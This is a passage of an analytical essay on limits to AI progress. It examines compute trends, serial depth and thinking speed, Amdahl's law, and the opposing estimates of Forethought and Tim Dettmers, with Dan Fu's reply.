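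The best models have used less of the available compute than the trend implied. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while fourfold growth a year would have meant about 32 times. Capability still kept rising. On Epoch AI's index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method with a different scale, the top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 15 that Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives for the period since April 2024. The study's forecast of large advances by 2030 therefore looks more plausible than the reason it gave for that forecast.

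### What justifies extending a trend

Norton asks which fact about the world supports the inference in an analogy, and the same question applies to trends. Scaling laws have held across many orders of magnitude and for images as well as text, which is good evidence that they will hold a little further. But there is no agreed theory of the scale at which they would break, so confidence in them should fall the further they are extrapolated. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* claims only that performance is likely to be relatively predictable over short horizons.

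A trend over time has weaker support than a scaling law because it depends on how much money, hardware and talent developers add each year. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 a year on their scale before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Extending the trend in September 2024 would have underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just then. In tests on artificial data with no change of speed, Ho and colleagues' method falsely detected a change 38 per cent of the time, so a forecaster can't rely on it to tell when a trend has changed.

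Projections from hardware limits can go wrong in the same way. Soon after GPT-4 appeared, an article in Asterisk estimated that a six-month training run spent about two and a half months moving data to and from memory. If that time could at most double and memory improved at its usual pace, compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. "That world looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040", the article added, though it presented this as one scenario and listed ways to relieve the memory problem. But the date also depended on the premise that the next generation would need far more compute than GPT-4, and GPT-5 arrived in 2025 after OpenAI changed its training methods.

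Leading developers no longer publish the training compute of their best models, which weakens every estimate in this section. Ho and colleagues had to measure the gain from compute on Meta's models because Meta disclosed enough about them. Scher had to leave out OpenAI's o1 for lack of a compute estimate, although o1 might have been the first model to reach Grok 3's level and might have used less compute than Grok 3. Even less data is available on post-training, the stage that made GPT-5 possible, so nobody outside the companies can reliably estimate how fast it is improving. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but unless it discloses the model's training compute, outsiders can test that prediction only against their own estimates.

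## From signal speed to speed of thought

Scaling laws and trends concern how much computation a task needs, but other arguments start from the speed of a machine's parts and concern how long thinking takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known figures in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Neurons work at a peak of about 200 cycles a second and a modern microprocessor at about two billion, ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links can carry them at the speed of light, 2.5 million times faster. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on the book, gives about two million for the second ratio, which is close to the figure for light in glass fibre.

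Writers often turn these ratios into claims about minds. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, claims that the laws of physics allow geniuses who think "tens of thousands (if not millions or billions)" of times faster than humans. Bostrom is more careful. He lists the ratios as hardware advantages and adds that slow neurons force the brain to do many things at once because it can't perform a long sequence of operations quickly.

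A machine whose parts are faster than the brain's will think faster by the same factor only if it needs about as many consecutive steps as the brain does, and the number of steps it needs varies enormously between tasks. A processor multiplies two ten-digit numbers in so few steps that it finishes about 10^11 times faster than a person with pen and paper, while the Blue Brain simulation needed so many steps that it ran far slower than a living brain.

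### Counting the brain's steps

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that the brain has time for few consecutive steps. A neuron takes a few thousandths of a second to respond to its inputs, and people can recognise a face in about half a second, so recognising a face can take only about 100 consecutive steps. Researchers called this the 100-step rule and used it to reject theories of perception that needed many more steps, as the AI programs of the time did, taking millions. Bostrom thinks the brain may take only a few dozen consecutive steps for anything it does in under a second.

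The brain must make up for this by working on many things at once, but there is a limit to how many. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* gives the example of detecting lines. The retina has more than a million output cells, which form about 10^12 pairs. With only 10^11 neurons, the brain can't have a separate neuron for each line joining two points on the retina.

The 100-step rule covers only quick mental acts. Someone who thinks about a problem for an hour has time for several hundred thousand steps, and nobody knows how many of them the problem requires.

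### Counting a language model's steps

The serial depth of a calculation can be far smaller than its number of operations. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but the depth is only ten, because a computer with enough processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper bounds on the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models for each token, getting 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. The true depth could be lower, because the same calculation might be arranged in fewer consecutive steps. The number of processors must also be limited, because otherwise a giant table listing the right output for every possible input would reduce almost any task to a few steps.

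Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for standard language models:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms, which are rounded up, appear because most of the steps come from adding long lists of numbers in pairs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, d = 16,384 and a maximum text length of 131,072 tokens, so its depth is about 11,300. Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open models that reason in ordinary language. They also report that OpenAI's chief scientist put the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

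People speak about two and a half words a second, which gives the brain about 40 steps per word under the 100-step rule. Each neural step does more than one arithmetic step, since adding 10,000 inputs in pairs already takes 14 arithmetic steps. At 15 arithmetic steps per neural step, the brain takes about 600 per word. Llama takes about 15,000 at 1.3 tokens per word, or 25 times as many. The comparison is rough, partly because speakers plan some words while saying others, so the brain may spend longer on each word than the gap between words suggests.

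The difference considerably reduces the speed advantage. If a chip completed one of Llama's steps on every tick of a 2-gigahertz clock, it would take about six microseconds per token, which is roughly 50,000 times as fast as speech rather than ten million times. For this model, the bridging premise therefore overstates the speed advantage by a factor of about 200, even on hardware with no idle time.

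A deeper model could be slower still, but it could also be better, since some problems seem to need many consecutive steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the example of planning when actions have uncertain results. If widely believed conjectures hold, no method can solve such problems in very few steps with a reasonable number of processors. But like the theorems about hard problems, this result doesn't establish how many steps any real plan needs.

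A simulated brain better supports the claim that physics allows very fast minds. Suppose a program updates every neuron once per millisecond of simulated time, and each update takes 100 consecutive steps. One second of thought then takes 100,000 steps, which a 2-gigahertz chip could complete in 50 microseconds, 20,000 times faster than the brain. This estimate is consistent with the "tens of thousands" in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, but it assumes such a simple simulation would think and the chips never wait for data.

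### How fast models write

Today's models run much more slowly than their serial depth would allow. Commercial services typically deliver text from large models at about 50 to 200 tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second, each token takes a hundredth of a second, or 20 million clock ticks, although the calculation is only about 11,000 steps deep.

Most of the delay comes from moving data. To produce a token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, and an H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read all 80 gigabytes of its memory. A model that filled that memory and used every parameter for every token could produce only about 40 tokens a second for one user. Developers avoid this limit by splitting the model across many chips or designing it to use only some of its parameters for each token.

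Specialised chips avoid much of the delay by keeping the model in fast on-chip memory. In May 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured about 2,500 tokens a second for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on hardware from Cerebras, which makes such chips. Nvidia reached about 1,000 with the same model on eight B200s after extensive tuning.

Adults read English silently at about 240 words a minute, speak at about 150, and write their own sentences at perhaps 20. The table compares these speeds with those of the models, using a conversion rate of 1.3 tokens per word.

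| Compared with a person | Model at 100 tokens a second | Model at 2,500 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | about 20 times faster | about 500 times faster |
| Speaking | about 30 times faster | about 750 times faster |
| Writing | about 200 times faster | about 6,000 times faster |

These ratios are three to six orders of magnitude below Bostrom's ten million. The first row compares a model's writing speed with a person's reading speed, but a model reads much faster than it writes because it can process all the tokens of a document together.

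The ratios for writing also overstate the advantage of models that reason at length before they answer. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer, at 100 tokens a second, takes nearly three and a half minutes. A person who needed no extra time to think would write an answer of that length in about 19 minutes, so the model is only five or six times faster. In effect, the model uses its faster parts to take more steps. At 100 tokens a second, it takes about 4 × 10^9 consecutive steps in an hour, around 10,000 times as many as the 100-step rule allows a person.

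### Work that cannot be hurried

Even a very fast thinker has to wait for some things. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the general point in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a fraction f of a job can't be speeded up, and the rest goes s times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

The result can't exceed 1/f, however large s becomes. Suppose a research project takes three years, including 11 days (1 per cent) of experiments that can't be sped up. An AI that did everything else instantly would still need those 11 days, so it couldn't finish the project more than 100 times faster, however fast it thought. The table shows the gain for other cases.

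| Share that cannot be hurried | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster | Thinking ten million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the share f is 10 per cent or more, thinking 100 times faster gives almost all the possible gain, so it makes little difference whether Bostrom's ratios apply to minds. The conclusion then depends on f, which physics doesn't determine.

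Estimates of f come from records of how people spend their time on projects, or from the judgement of people who work on them. Both are hard to use. A biologist may spend an hour setting up an experiment and write a grant application during the week it runs. A timesheet would show one hour of laboratory work, even though the next experiment had to wait a week. The relevant share is the fraction of time in the longest chain of dependent tasks that is spent waiting, which few records measure.

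Past projects also reflect the habits of people, for whom thinking is slow and laborious. A faster thinker could reduce the waiting by spending the equivalent of years choosing the most informative experiment, or by replacing some experiments with calculation. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson made a related criticism of Amdahl's law, which assumes the size of the job stays fixed. He pointed out that people with faster machines usually take on larger jobs. Similarly, a researcher who can't finish sooner may still get a better result. Some waits are still hard to avoid. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts survival well enough.

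The same premise appears in an argument about runaway progress. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles every two years of work, AIs that do the research will double their own speed after two years, again after one more year, then after another six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite. But if 10 per cent of the original two years goes on building the new machines and can't be sped up, every doubling takes at least 73 days. Speed then never becomes infinite, although it could still grow about 32-fold a year. If the share is 50 per cent, each doubling takes at least a year. Any share above zero rules out infinite speed, but how fast progress would be depends on the share.

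### Light delay and the size of minds

The speed of light also gives rise to an argument in the opposite direction, that large minds must be slow. The same delay appeared among the limits on training runs in 2030, and Bledsoe's bound on memory rests on it too. Sandberg measures the problem with a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × step time)

S is the number of steps a part could take while a signal crosses the machine. For the brain, a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres a second and a step time of one millisecond give an S of about 1. A human thought takes hundreds of milliseconds to form. Sandberg infers that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres before light delay began to slow it. Bostrom likewise calculates that a signal could make a round trip between any two parts of an electronic system as large as a dwarf planet within 10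 milliseconds.

A faster mind has to be proportionally smaller. By Sandberg's reasoning, a mind a million times faster than a person's could be at most 30 metres across, and one a billion times faster only three centimetres. If the brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s, doing it a billion times faster takes 10^24. At the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate for conventional chips, this would release 3.4 gigawatts of heat in a space the size of a walnut. Even at 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, it would release 34 megawatts. The "billions" in the supplement would therefore need some other technology, or a mind whose parts don't have to communicate as often as a brain's. A million-fold speed-up at 10^15 FLOP/s would release 3.4 megawatts spread over 30 metres, which is much easier to cool.

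Sandberg also describes Zeus, an imaginary computer in the form of a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the Earth's mass. Its processors switch in a trillionth of a second, but light takes 0.03 seconds to travel from the centre to the surface. S is about 4 × 10^10, so a processor could take tens of billions of steps while waiting for data from the far side. If Zeus had to work as a single mind as tightly connected as ours, it could think at about human speed but not much faster. Another of his designs, a swarm of computers around the Sun, has average delays of 11 minutes, which would make such a mind thousands of times slower than a person.

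But the argument from delay also takes a premise from the brain, about how often the parts of a mind must exchange information. Sandberg doubts that they need to do so often. Low-level systems in the brain handle most perception and behaviour quickly, and slower ones step in when needed. People experience their minds as unified despite these delays, and even after surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. He conjectures that a much larger mind could have more such levels, with quick local parts doing most of the processing. Zeus's basic processors would be clusters about 0.3 millimetres across, small enough for light to cross in one step. How much a mind would lose by being organised this way is unknown, and can't be worked out from the speed of light alone.

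### Faster and more intelligent

A mind could also think faster without thinking any better. Hutter separates the two by imagining an agent and its environment both running a thousand times faster. They do exactly what they did before, only sooner, and the agent can't notice the change unless it can see an outside clock. He suggests that if machines were merely faster than us, we might be able to follow them by playing a recording in slow motion.

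If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to consider each decision, which should make its decisions better. But less information reaches it per hour of its own time. To a mind running ten million times faster than a person, a day's wait for a laboratory result would feel like 27,000 years. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. For example, a detective with all the evidence from a crime scene will benefit from another day of thought, but probably not from another century of it.

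The benefit of extra time also depends on the method. A chess program that searches further ahead usually finds better moves. Hutter notes that many AI methods likewise improve the longer they run, but that on complicated problems, especially those involving learning, they stop improving before they reach the best possible answer.

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, makes a stronger objection. As the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises it, no increase in the speed of a dog's thinking would let it beat a decent human player at chess. Hutter similarly observes that humans are "not faster but more intelligent than dogs". The example shows that speed can't replace an ability that is missing altogether, but a language model already plays some chess and solves some research problems. Extra steps can improve such a system's answers, as developers found when they trained models to reason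 at length. Finding out how much further they help requires giving the same model more time on each kind of task and measuring the results.

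## Two arguments from similar physics to opposite conclusions

Two arguments about the limits of computing reached opposite conclusions about AI. In March, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) put the remaining room for improvement at 23 orders of magnitude or more. In December, Tim Dettmers, who made the 2015 estimate of the brain's computing power described earlier, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that developers have one or two years of scaling left. At the recent pace of fourfold growth a year, that would be about one order of magnitude. Forethought and Dettmers hardly disagree about physics, so the difference must come from their other premises.

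### Forethought's estimate

Forethought investigated how far AI could go if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. They could write better software, design better chips and build more chips, and each gain would help with the next. In simplified models of this process, progress becomes infinitely fast. Forethought calls that implausible and asks where each kind of gain would stop. It sets aside human obstacles such as regulation, and acknowledges that diminishing returns could slow progress long before any physical limit does. It published the result as a rough research note to get feedback.

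Forethought measures every gain in effective compute. The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. The table lists the premises in order, with the source of each.

| Premise | Gain (orders of magnitude) | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| A person learns with 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime | | Brain |
| GPT-6 will take 10^29 FLOP to train | | Past trend |
| A computation in GPT-6 is as useful as one in a brain | 5 | Brain and current models |
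| Better data and algorithms could beat human learning | 4 to 10 | Brain |
| One joule is enough for 3 × 10^20 erasures | | Physics |
| A FLOP erases about 10 bits | | Engineering |
| Present chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule | 6.5 | Engineering |
| AI's share of electricity could rise from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30% | 2 | Economic judgement |
| Solar power on Earth could multiply energy capture by 3,000 | 3.5 | Physics and engineering |
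| Solar power in space could multiply it by a further billion | 9 | Physics and engineering |

Forethought takes 12 orders of magnitude as the midpoint for software and rounds the other totals down to 6 for chip technology and 5 for chip production on Earth. Effective compute could then rise by 12 from software alone, 18 from software and chip technology together, and 23 from all three, or 32 if the machines captured the Sun's whole output.

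The energy figures are the easiest to check. If the factor of 3,000 applies to the world's electricity supply, which averages about 3.4 terawatts, it means collecting about 10^16 watts, roughly a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the ground. The Sun's total output is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so a further billionfold is the right size. Physics allows collectors on either scale, though neither figure shows that anyone would build them.

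Software accounts for 12 of the 23 orders of magnitude, and the derivation of that figure uses no physical law. Forethought compares training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, with a child's learning while growing up. If GPT-6 takes 10^29 FLOP to train, a person learns with 10^24, and a computation is equally useful in both, then the model's training is 10^5 times less efficient.

It then argues that human learning is far from the best possible. People spend little of their time on focused study, and the material could be much better. Brains are also "severely undertrained", meaning they get little data for their size. Evolution searched blindly and under biological constraints. People also differ widely in ability and have to coordinate through language. Forethought takes the resulting figure of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude from an estimate by Davidson and Houlden.

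These are all reasons to think that some improvement is possible, but they don't determine its size. If a learner could be 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficient than a person, it would reach an adult's abilities with between 10^14 and 10^20 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would take between a tenth of a second and 28 hours to perform that many. At the low end, the learner would have about one operation for each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so it would need a much smaller network than the brain or some way of learning that does almost no computation on most of the network. No theorem rules this out, but the only evidence for it is a judgement about how badly brains learn.

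### Changing Forethought's numbers

Forethought got its figure for GPT-6 by assuming that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, about 10,000-fold. If training runs had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, they would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

Electricity gives another check. The largest data centre operating that month had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, 35 times the power Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If its operators already had the whole 24-fold saving that Epoch AI expected by 2030 from better chips, lower precision and longer training, they could perform about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in one run. A run of 10^29 FLOP would have needed several such sites, so 10^27 or 10^28 is a more plausible assumption.

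| Assumed training compute of GPT-6 | Gap to a human lifetime | Total for software | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 3 | 7 to 13 | 10 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 4 | 8 to 14 | 11 |
| 10^29 FLOP | 5 | 9 to 15 | 12 |

The correction removes at most two orders of magnitude from the total of 23. The human figure is less certain. Carlsmith's favoured range for the brain implies that a lifetime's learning takes between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, and the widest range in his study reaches 10^30. If a lifetime took 10^30 FLOP, people would learn less efficiently than a GPT-6 trained with 10^29 FLOP, and the first step in the argument would give a loss of one order of magnitude instead of a gain of five.

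The calculation also depends on what GPT-6 can do. Forethought treats a computation in GPT-6 as equal in value to one in a brain, but warns that it could be worth more or less. If GPT-6 is less capable than a person with the same running compute, its training is even less efficient than the comparison suggests, which leaves more room for improvement. GPT-6 stands in for a system that matches a person, and the calculation should use that system's training compute. Cotra's neural network anchors, for example, put this at 10^30 to 10^36 FLOP, which would raise the first step from 5 orders of magnitude to between 6 and 12.

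For chips, the physics is well established, but the conversion to FLOPs is generous. Forethought assumes about 10 bit erasures per 8-bit FLOP, while the most efficient current multiplier design needs 512. At 512 erasures, Landauer's limit allows about 6 × 10^17 FLOP per joule, and the room for improvement falls from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 4.8. Forethought counts only 2 orders of magnitude for conventional chips, based on Epoch AI's estimate of about 200-fold, and adds that reversible computers could exceed 6.5.

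None of these changes brings the total anywhere near zero. But the total measures only headroom, so what it implies about capability depends on how much each further order of magnitude adds. On Ho and colleagues' scale, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability, and GPT-5 is 1.05 above GPT-4. If that rate held throughout, 12 orders of magnitude would add more than four times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and 23 would add more than eight times that gap. If each further order of magnitude instead added only half as much as the one before, any number of them would together add less than 0.8, which is smaller than that gap. Forethought's expectation that high limits could make ultimate capabilities extreme depends on which of these cases is closer to the truth.

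### Dettmers's case against AGI

Dettmers argues that people in AI discuss intelligence as an abstract idea and forget that "computation is physical". He later wrote that a language model had produced more than 95 per cent of the essay's text from his dictation, so it makes more sense to test his premises than his exact wording.

| Premise | Source of the premise |
|---|---|
| Moving data costs more and more relative to computing with it | Physics and engineering |
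| The transformer is close to physically optimal | Current models |
| Human brains are as large as mothers can feed | Brain |
| Linear progress needs exponential resources | Past trend |
| GPUs have used up their large gains | Engineering and past trend |
| Gains from joining GPUs into racks will run out in 2026 or 2027 | Engineering |
| AGI has to include economically useful physical work | Definition |

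The first premise is his strongest. A processor keeps the data it is using in small nearby stores called caches. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest one but are slower because signals have further to travel. As transistors shrink, arithmetic takes fewer resources and memory takes up more of the chip. Dettmers says that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 FLOP/s, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough. Energy figures that Ho and colleagues collected support him, since reading 16 bits from main memory takes about 500 times as much energy as one FP16 operation.

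He overstates one detail, that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. The delay in a plain wire does grow this way, but the energy grows only in proportion to length, and designers insert amplifiers so that the delay does too. His main point still holds, but its effect on AI depends on how much data a program has to move, and wires don't determine that.

Dettmers fills this gap with the premise about the transformer. Any useful network, he argues, has to process information locally and also gather it from further away, and the transformer does both in the simplest way. He allows that research might improve the gathering step, with diminishing returns. But his conclusion covers systems that nobody has designed yet, so it needs a proof that no other design could do the same tasks while moving far less data, and he doesn't give one. The brain is evidence against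 such a general limit, since it supports the full range of human abilities on 20 watts.

Dettmers has an answer to that in an earlier forum comment, posted as tim_dettmers. He wrote that the brain packs computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer we could ever design, and that a silicon copy of it would overheat or be impossible to manufacture. That may be true of a copy. A machine that spreads the work over a large building doesn't have this cooling problem, although its signals have to travel further.

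In the essay he uses the brain differently. He says that a primate's average calorie intake predicts its number of neurons with 99 per cent accuracy, and that humans escaped the usual limit by cooking. Pregnancy, he says, set the next limit, because a mother's gut couldn't absorb enough to feed two larger brains. He concludes that human intelligence has reached a physical boundary and that digital computers are close to the same limits. The conclusion about computers is an analogy, but his argument about primates depends on how much energy they can get from food. Data centres don't have that limit, and one with a capacity of 946 megawatts could draw as much power as 47 million brains.

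The premise about exponential resources comes from the history of research. Dettmers argues that each further improvement should take more resources than the last, because physical resources interfere with one another when concentrated in one place and because ideas in a mature field are mostly refinements of earlier ones. His main example is particle physics, where experiments at the Large Hadron Collider cost billions and have mostly ruled out theories. For language models, the scaling laws are better evidence than physics. They show that equal gains require equal multiples of compute, so steady improvement takes exponentially more of it.

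He then argues that improving hardware once hid this cost. While GPUs improved exponentially, developers got steady progress for steady spending, but now they have to pay exponentially more. He says GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on one-time improvements such as 16-bit arithmetic, matrix-multiplication circuits, faster memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He expects no more large gains of this kind.

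Some outside evidence supports Dettmers. In *The Reticle Limit*, Anderson (2026) analysed a marketed 30-fold improvement between generations of AI chips. Without what he calls a one-time accounting trick, the improvement is 18-fold, and the underlying hardware improved by 47 per cent. The computer architect John Hennessy likewise lists slowing progress in chip manufacture and limited memory bandwidth among the obstacles to AGI. But in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, Hennessy (2026) also says that demand for computation grows about fourfold a year, roughly twice the rate at which GPUs improve. Developers must have made up the difference by buying more chips, so their costs were already rising exponentially before the date when Dettmers says this began.

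GPUs also improved after 2018 without new features. The V100 of 2017 already had 16-bit arithmetic, matrix circuits and fast stacked memory. The H100 of 2022 performs roughly eight times as many FP16 operations a second on a little over twice the power, which is more than three times as many per joule. This doesn't refute Dettmers, since he measures performance per unit of cost, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that all improvement since 2018 came from one-off additions. Ho and colleagues also estimate that conventional chips could still improve about 200-fold over the H100, which conflicts with his claim that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully. At a gain of only 47 per cent in energy efficiency per generation, an improvement that large would take nearly 14 generations.

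Dettmers's conclusion depends heavily on his definition of AGI. He says that true AGI must be able to do physical work, which he calls the largest part of the economy. He expects robots to have little impact, because data from the physical world is expensive to collect, factories already use specialised machines, and many unsolved tasks are not worth solving. For example, unloading his dishwasher takes him two minutes, and sewing sleeves onto T-shirts pays too little. But a lack of demand for a sleeve-sewing robot doesn't show that one is impossible. One reader, in *Comments on: Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), suggested caring for elderly people and those with dementia as a valuable job for a general-purpose robot. The reader also objected that Dettmers had considered only GPUs and ignored analogue devices, which their developers hope will be far more efficient.

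The list omits one premise because Dettmers never states it. To get from "one or two more years of scaling" to "AGI will not happen", he must assume that AGI requires more compute than developers will have when scaling stops. He gives no figure for that requirement. His 2015 estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain doesn't supply one, because it was not an estimate of the compute necessary for AGI.

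### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level GPU programs at the cloud company Together AI, replied within a week. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his post, he accepts that the constraints are real but argues that present systems are nowhere near them. Recent training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, used only about 20 per cent of the FLOPs their chips could in theory perform. Running finished models often uses less than 10 per cent.

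This low utilisation is partly the same fact that Dettmers relies on. Chips stand idle largely because they are waiting for data. Dettmers infers that the extra FLOPs are useless, while Fu infers that better programs could use them. Fu has reason to think so, because he helped develop FlashAttention, which computes the same result as the standard attention step in a transformer but reads from memory much less often.

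By his figure, perfect use of the chips would multiply the useful computation in training by five. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the upper limit on use of Nvidia's older A100 at about 60 per cent, even with all the techniques available in 2022, which would mean a threefold gain. At fourfold growth a year, a factor of three to five amounts to roughly one extra year. Fu also mentions training with 4-bit numbers, which might double the gain again. Together these could produce the extra order of magnitude promised in the summary, but scaling would still stop only a year or two after Dettmers's date.

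Fu's other main point is that models are "a lagging indicator", because developers trained current models on older hardware. Results from clusters of 100,000 or more latest-generation GPUs were not yet available. By a rough estimate, even 100,000 of the older H100s, running at 20 per cent utilisation for 100 days, would perform 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly nine times GPT-4's training compute. At 60 per cent utilisation, they would perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

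This strengthens the case for further progress, though it doesn't show that AGI will result. Fu also needs a premise about what a model trained with ten or a hundred times more compute could do. His evidence that AI is already useful is stronger, since current models help people write high-performance GPU programs. According to the episode notes for their podcast debate, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Fu and Dettmers converged on usefulness and on how widely people adopt the technology.

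### What has happened since

Dettmers published in December 2025, so his "maybe one, maybe two more years" would end in December 2026 or December 2027, and neither date had passed by October 2026. He also suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau in AI progress, but up to September 2026 the best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising about as fast as it had since 2024.

However, his claim is about scaling, and the index measures the combined effect of scaling, better algorithms and more post-training. Without published figures for training compute, outsiders can't say how much of the rise came from larger runs. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026), a post by someone who supported the training of a very large model, describes how Microsoft and OpenAI built a huge new supercomputer for the successor to GPT-4 and got a model that "wasn't very good". OpenAI withdrew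 the model, GPT-4.5, in July 2025. This supports Dettmers's warning that hardware becomes a liability when research brings larger gains than scale. It is weaker evidence that scaling has stopped working, since GPT-4.5 was about as good as expected for its compute.

Hardware supply shows no sign of reaching a physical limit in 2027. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel names logic chips, memory and power as the main constraints. He expects a severe shortage of memory and little difficulty with power in the United States. He also expects ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, to become a constraint by 2030. His interviewer calculated that the $600 billion of capital spending then forecast for four large technology companies would rent nearly 50 gigawatts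 of computing for a year, although the capacity would arrive over several years. A shortage of memory or printing machines could slow scaling as much as a physical limit would, but companies can relieve it by building factories.

Dettmers's own work also bears on his premises. In January 2026 he described a coding agent that he and a few colleagues had trained, at first on 32 GPUs. They used a larger model to generate the training data, and their 32-billion-parameter model matched or beat the larger one on code from particular repositories. Earlier he had raised a small model's score on a test of fixing software bugs from zero to 24 per cent, close to a leading model's 25 per cent, mostly by correcting the errors it made when calling tools. These large gains from few resources fit his view that small teams can compete, but they count against applying "linear progress needs exponential resources"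 to software, at least where easy gains remain. The larger models the work drew on had already taken a great deal of compute to train.

In September, Dettmers (2026) reported in *dlab Open Source Week* running a language model on a Mac at 450 tokens a second, with high-quality output, using only 1.5 bits per parameter. Nine months earlier he had written that gains from number formats were exhausted and that any further change would trade memory against computing efficiency. The new result may involve such a trade. But by his own account moving data uses the most resources, and a format that takes up less than half the memory of 4-bit numbers reduces the amount of data to move.

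The next two years can test only part of his argument. If training runs are still growing in 2028 and models are still improving because of it, he was wrong about when scaling would end. If scaling has ended by then, he was right about the date, but the cause could as easily be a lack of money, memory chips or demand as physics. His claim that "AGI will not happen" has no deadline, so it could be refuted but never confirmed. Refuting it would take a system that meets his definition, and a system that did all office work but no physical work would not meet it.

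### Exchanging the premises

Forethought and Dettmers reach opposite conclusions, but both can accept that each equal step of progress requires multiplying resources by the same factor. They disagree about how many more times resources can be multiplied by that factor.

| | Forethought | Dettmers |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips | 2 orders of magnitude for conventional chips, 6 near Landauer's limit | No meaningful gain |
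| More chips | 5 on Earth, 14 with the Sun's output | One or two more years of growth |
| Better software | 12 | Small refinements to a nearly optimal design |
| What human-level AI needs | A person's learning as the yardstick | No figure, but physical work must count |

Suppose Dettmers kept his view of hardware but assumed that software would keep improving at a past rate. The studies described earlier found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls between about threefold and 20-fold a year. At sixfold, Ho and colleagues' central estimate, software alone adds 0.8 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, more than the 0.6 that fourfold growth in training compute supplies. Developers could then stop enlarging their training runs in 2027 and still progress at least as fast as larger runs had allowed. Changing that one assumption would reverse his conclusion that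 progress is nearly over. The trend is uncertain and may not last, but he needs a reason to expect it to stop, and the only one he gives is that transformers are nearly optimal. He weakens that claim by pointing out that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai reached the frontier without many resources, since they must have found ways to need less compute.

Conversely, if Forethought adopted Dettmers's view of software, its 12 orders of magnitude from software would vanish, and AI that could improve only its own software would have almost no room to improve. About 11 orders of magnitude would remain from chips and energy, or 7 if chips stayed conventional. Reversing the conclusion altogether would also require replacing the premise that more effective compute keeps bringing large gains in capability. Neither swap of premises changes the figure of 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule or the energy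 needed to move a bit.

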